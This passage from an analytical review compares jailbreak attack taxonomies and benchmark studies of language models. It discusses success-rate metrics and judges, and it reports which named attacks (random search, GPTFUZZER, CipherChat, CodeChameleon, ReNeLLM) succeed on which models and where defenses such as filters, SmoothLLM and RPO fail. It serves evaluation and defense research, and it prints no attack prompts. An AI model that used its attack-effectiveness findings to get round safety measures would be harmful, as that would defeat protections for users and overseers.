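Hong and colleagues still divide attacks first by access. They define gray-box access but give it no branch in their taxonomy. They put attacks on decoding under black-box, with a note that these are really gray-box. This placement conflicts with their definition of black-box access as input and output only. A classification by access should help a vendor decide whether to show customers token probabilities, but with this one the vendor would have to find the note.

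Xu and colleagues move access to a column in their table, with separate entries for white-box attacks, black-box attacks, and black-box attacks that use a substitute model. Little is lost, because all six white-box attacks and all three that use a substitute are logprob-based, and every attack outside that class needs only ordinary queries. The pattern is neat partly because Xu and colleagues exclude fine-tuning attacks, the most troublesome white-box class in Yi et al.'s survey. Peláez-González and colleagues also record access in a table, and they use it to subdivide the attacks that exploit a lack of robustness, arguing that the subgroups need different defenses.

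Classifying attacks by access first still makes sense for a vendor deciding whether to offer fine-tuning or publish a model's weights. For most other readers, a table column for access is probably better, because it shows who can carry out an attack without determining how attacks are grouped. The column could also hold two values for an attack like GCG, one for building the string and one for using it. Xu and colleagues' column lists only one for GCG, white-box.

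## How success is measured, and whether the classes predict it

Three groups have compared enough attacks side by side to check whether attacks in the same class behave alike. Their numbers all depend on how they decided whether a reply counted as a success.

### Success rates and judges

Yi and colleagues define the attack success rate as

ASR = N_success / N_total

where N_total is the number of jailbreak prompts tried and N_success is the number that worked. Anyone can count the prompts, but the number of successes depends on the judge. A keyword judge looks for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts a success if it finds none. An LLM judge is a language model that reads the prompt and the reply, then returns a yes-or-no verdict or a score. Some LLM judges consider several things at once. StrongREJECT, for instance, scores whether the model refused, whether the answer matches the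 request and whether it is realistic.

In this invented example, two judges score the same five replies to harmful requests:

| Reply | Keyword judge | Judge of content |
|---|---|---|
| A plain refusal | Failure | Failure |
| An apology, then harmful instructions | Failure | Success |
| Harmful instructions | Success | Success |
| A helpful answer to a different, harmless question | Success | Failure |
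| Gibberish | Success | Failure |
| **ASR** | **60%** | **40%** |

The rates are only 20 points apart, but the judges disagree about three of the five replies. Disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel, so two judges can report similar rates while counting different replies as successes.

The text given to a judge can affect the measured success rate more than the choice of judge. Hong and colleagues saved the replies to one attack, ABJAttack, and scored them twice with the judge from HarmBench, a widely used test suite. This judge reads a reply together with a description of the harmful behavior. It marked 83% to 94% of the replies as harmful when the description was the attacker's rewritten prompt, but 3% to 18% when it was the original request. The gap was 71 to 87 points, depending on which helper model had written the attack prompts. Another judge, which was given only the reply,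 marked 27% to 61% as harmful. Hong and colleagues use this judge for their main results, but they had no human labels to show which figures were closest to the truth.

Xu and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the judge should see the jailbreak prompt. They first define success by comparing the reply with the original request, and explain why the judge should not see the jailbreak prompt. A few pages later, their formula for attack success rate (ASR) includes that prompt in the judge's input. This may be only a slip in notation, but readers need to know which version the experiments used.

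### Perplexity, datasets and toolkits

The survey's other metric is perplexity, which attackers try to keep low to get past filters. For a text of n tokens, the formula is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log Pr(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

where Pr is the probability the model gives each token after reading the earlier ones. As an illustration, suppose that three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their logarithms add up to −6 log 2, so the average is −2 log 2, and exp(2 log 2) is 4. The text is as hard to predict as one in which every token has a probability of 1/4. A fourth token with a probability of 1/1,024 would raise the perplexity to 16, which is why a short string of gibberish can give an attack away.

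Yi and colleagues note that attack papers usually compute perplexity with the target model, while defense papers more often use a separate, state-of-the-art model. A low perplexity in an attack paper therefore doesn't show that the prompt would pass a particular filter.

The survey lists 14 datasets in a table, from JailbreakBench with 200 items to DoAnythingNow with 107,250. Ten are only in English, two are only in Chinese and two use both languages, so they are of little use for studying attacks that translate requests into less common languages. The table describes only XSTest and JailbreakBench as mixing harmful and harmless requests, although testers need harmless ones to measure over-refusal. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so it can test what a model knows about safety but not whether the model would write something harmful.

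Yi and colleagues also describe four toolkits that automate testing. HarmBench generates test cases, runs them and uses classifiers to compute the ASR. Safety-Prompts does similar work for Chinese models, with a language model scoring the replies. JailbreakBench stores attack prompts, defenses and judges for reuse. EasyJailbreak lets users combine their own questions and templates, then modifies the prompts, runs them and scores the replies. Shared tools make it easier to vary only the attack, provided that researchers also use the same settings.

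### Attacks that start from a seed

In JailbreakRadar (2025), Chu and colleagues found that one class did predict weakness against defenses. They ran 17 attacks on nine models, using 160 forbidden questions from 16 categories, and tested the attacks against eight defenses. Heuristic-based attacks need an initial prompt, or seed, to improve on. GPTFUZZER, for example, varies existing jailbreak templates. These attacks could reach high success rates, but defenses stopped them easily. One plausible reason is that the variants keep features of their seeds, so a defense that detects the seeds often detects the variants too.

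Xu and colleagues' results support this finding. They tested five defenses on two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and measured each defense by the share of an attack's successes that it removes, so cutting an ASR from 40% to 10% counts as 75%. If we average their figures for each of the 13 attacks, the highest averages are about 90% for GPTFUZZER and 89% for Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search, which also starts from a handwritten template. The lowest are 46% for PAIR, whose attacking model writes fluent prompts, and 38% for ActorBreaker, which spreads the attack over a conversation.

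The survey has no class for seed-based attacks. Yi and colleagues put GPTFUZZER under black-box prompt rewriting and random search under white-box gradient-based attacks, so a developer using their taxonomy would have no reason to expect the two to respond alike. The closest subclass, genetic algorithms, leaves out random search.

### Large differences within a class

Xu and colleagues (2026) tested their 13 attacks on ten models released from 2023 to 2025:

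- GPT-3.5 Turbo, o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash
- Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-235B
- Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-V3

Eight of the attacks also appear in the survey. The table gives their success rates without any added defense, alongside both classifications.

| Attack | Survey's class | Xu and colleagues' type | Average ASR, ten models | ASR on Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
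| ReNeLLM | Template completion | Strategy | 66.6% | 79.5% |
| Random search | Gradient-based | Logprob | 57.7% | 5.0% |
| GPTFUZZER | Prompt rewriting | Template | 52.2% | 1.0% |
| PAIR | LLM-based generation | LLM | 50.2% | 14.0% |
| PAP (persuasion) | LLM-based generation | Strategy | 48.6% | 15.0% |
| MultiJail (translation) | Prompt rewriting | Flaw | 29.7% | 17.0% |
| CipherChat | Prompt rewriting | Flaw | 27.4% | 42.5% |
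| DrAttack | Prompt rewriting | Strategy | 25.6% | 2.5% |

Xu and colleagues' types predict these averages poorly. The averages for their strategy-based attacks range from 25.6% to 66.6%, and the rates on Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone range from 2.5% to 79.5%. The survey's classes seem at first to predict the averages better. Its two LLM-based generation attacks are within two points of each other, and three of its four prompt rewriting attacks are between 25% and 30%. The exception is GPTFUZZER, which doesn't fit the prompt rewriting class well.

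The pattern is much weaker for individual models. CipherChat did far worse than PAIR and PAP on average, but far better on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a developer had tested that model with DrAttack and assumed that other rewriting attacks would do equally badly, they would have missed a 42.5% success rate. The agreement in the averages could also be due to chance, since there are only eight attacks and two of them are the only ones in their classes.

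The choice of model often mattered more than the class of attack. Random search succeeded at least 91% of the time on six models, 5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and never on the other three. Xu and colleagues observe that the strongest attacks on older models, including random search and GPTFUZZER, had almost no success on some newer ones. Testing only those two attacks would have made Claude 3.7 Sonnet look nearly immune, but ReNeLLM succeeded on it more often than on the average model. The paper's text gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1-mini an average ASR of about 17%, but the results table lists 23.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 16.8% for o1-mini.

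### Rankings that depend on one attack

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested 20 attacks and nine defenses on 11 models. They could reach six hosted models only through an interface: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2. They ran the other five themselves, which allowed white-box attacks: Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B, Phi-4, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-6B. The newest models in any of the three studies, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, are from late 2025, so the success rates are a poor guide to models available at the end of 2026.

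Each combination of model, attack and defense used the same 100 harmful requests. Hong and colleagues chose half because models often answered them without an attack and half because models rarely did, so the requests are not a sample of what attackers ask for.

They found no stable ranking of attack classes. Against defended hosted models, attacks that disguise or transform the prompt led by 2.3 points, but they trailed by 1.7 points when the researchers left out CodeChameleon, which hides requests in code. On the five local models, attacks in which a language model searches for or refines prompts led by 3.9 points, but they trailed by 2.0 without GPTFUZZER. Changing a single attack's settings could shift its success rate by more than either gap. For example, changing only the helper model in ABJAttack raised its success rate against Qwen3-8B from 27% to 61%.

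Averages obscured weaknesses here too. The 16 black-box attacks had an average ASR of only 4.7% on GPT-5.2, but GPTFUZZER reached 41.8%. Most of the fixed disguises almost never worked on the same model.

A low success rate can also mean that the model didn't understand the request. Hong and colleagues separate the replies that an attack turns from safe to harmful from those it turns from harmful to safe. The second kind occurs when a model answers a plain harmful request but fails to give a harmful answer to the disguised version. The ASR under attack is then

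ASR without attack + newly harmful − no longer harmful

Under the 16 black-box attacks, the hosted models' rate of harmful replies is 10.3% + 20.4% − 4.2% = 26.5%. For the local models it is 36.0% + 21.2% − 20.3%, or about 36.8% using unrounded figures. The attacks produced new harmful replies at nearly the same rate in both groups, but they also prevented many more harmful replies that the local models gave without them. On Ministral-8B, the average attack reduced harmful output from 55.2% to 24.8%. The researchers found cases in which a model had failed to understand text that an attack had reversed, encoded or drawn with keyboard characters.

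The study's most stable result about classes was that attacks that disguise a request or split it into pieces spoiled over 20% of replies on the local models but under 5% on the hosted ones. The difference remained whichever attack the researchers left out, and a second judge gave the same result. This complicates Yi et al.'s expectation that better models will recognize disguised requests more easily. GPT-5.2 fits that expectation, but CodeChameleon succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 68% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4. A model has to understand a disguised request before it can refuse or answer it, so greater ability can help the attacker until safety training teaches the model to refuse such requests.

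### The survey's takeaways on defenses

Hong and colleagues measured how many attacks each defense stopped and how it affected performance in ordinary use. The table shows seven of the nine defenses, with the change in accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions. The figures for hosted and local models are not directly comparable, because the local models also faced four white-box attacks.

| Defense | Models | ASR without and with defense | Change in accuracy, points |
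|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter (phrase list) | Hosted | 26.5% → 2.7% | −60.6 |
| Input filter (word list) | Hosted | 26.6% → 9.9% | −69.0 |
| JailGuard | Hosted | 26.6% → 16.5% | −18.2 |
| SmoothLLM | Hosted | 26.5% → 22.8% | −2.8 |
| Perplexity filter | Local | 37.7% → 34.9% | −0.8 |
| GradSafe | Local | 38.3% → 36.8% | −3.0 |
| RPO | Local | 37.9% → 41.2% | −1.8 |

The output filter stopped the most attacks on hosted models, but it cut accuracy from 89.2% to under 30%. The filter is a crude baseline that looks for listed phrases, so this result does not show that a trained guard model would reduce accuracy as much.

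Yi and colleagues conclude that prompt-detection filters work well against white-box attacks such as GCG but block too many harmless prompts. The perplexity filter in the table is not a fair test of these claims, because Hong and colleagues use it to screen the model's *outputs* rather than prompts. Its results seem to contradict both claims, since it stopped few attacks and barely reduced the model's usefulness. Hong and colleagues' input filter does screen prompts, and it reduced usefulness considerably, but it relies on a list of words rather than perplexity.

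Xu and colleagues used Llama Guard to screen prompts, and this cut the number of successful random search attacks by over 99% on both models they tested. Successful attacks using PAIR's fluent prompts fell by about 25% on Mistral and not at all on Llama. This fits the survey's view that detection catches some kinds of attack much better than others. The warning about harmless prompts did not hold in their tests, where Llama Guard caused little or no loss of accuracy on mathematics and logic questions. But such questions rarely resemble harmful requests, so they are an easy test for a filter.

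Yi and colleagues worry mainly that the random changes in prompt perturbation give unstable results. SmoothLLM stopped few attacks, and on the local models it turned 9.1% of replies from safe to harmful. It was also the slowest of the nine defenses, at 104 seconds per run, followed by JailGuard at 80. These long run times are a serious drawback for methods that Yi and colleagues call the mainstream of jailbreak defense.

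RPO, the optimized defensive string by Zhou and colleagues, works against both handwritten jailbreaks and GCG, according to the survey. In Hong and colleagues' tests, it reduced GPTFUZZER's success by 36 points but made several other attacks, including GCG, more successful. On average, harmful output rose by 3.2 points under the main judge, showed no clear change under the HarmBench judge, and fell by 2.0 points under the keyword judge. A link in the survey's diagram can therefore hold in the original experiment but not in another.

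Yi et al. describe gradient analysis as fast and light on compute, but warn that a detector may fail on unfamiliar prompts. GradSafe, the method by Xie et al. that the survey describes, reduced harmful output by only 1.3 points in matched comparisons. This reduction was statistically detectable but too small to matter much in practice. The comparisons do not show whether unfamiliar prompts were the reason it was so small.

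Hidden State Guard, a defense in Xu and colleagues' tests, uses a model's internal representation of the prompt rather than its gradients. On both models, it cut successes by at least 96% for 11 of the 13 attacks, but by less than half for ActorBreaker's conversations and MultiJail's translations. Internal signals can evidently work well, and these two failures are the kind we would expect from the survey's warning.

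Defenses that do well against fixed attacks have often failed against attacks adapted to them. Yi and colleagues warn of this danger for system prompt safeguards and gradient analysis, and it also applies to the best results in the newer studies. A defense that holds existing attacks to a 2.7% success rate would probably do worse against a determined attacker who had studied it.
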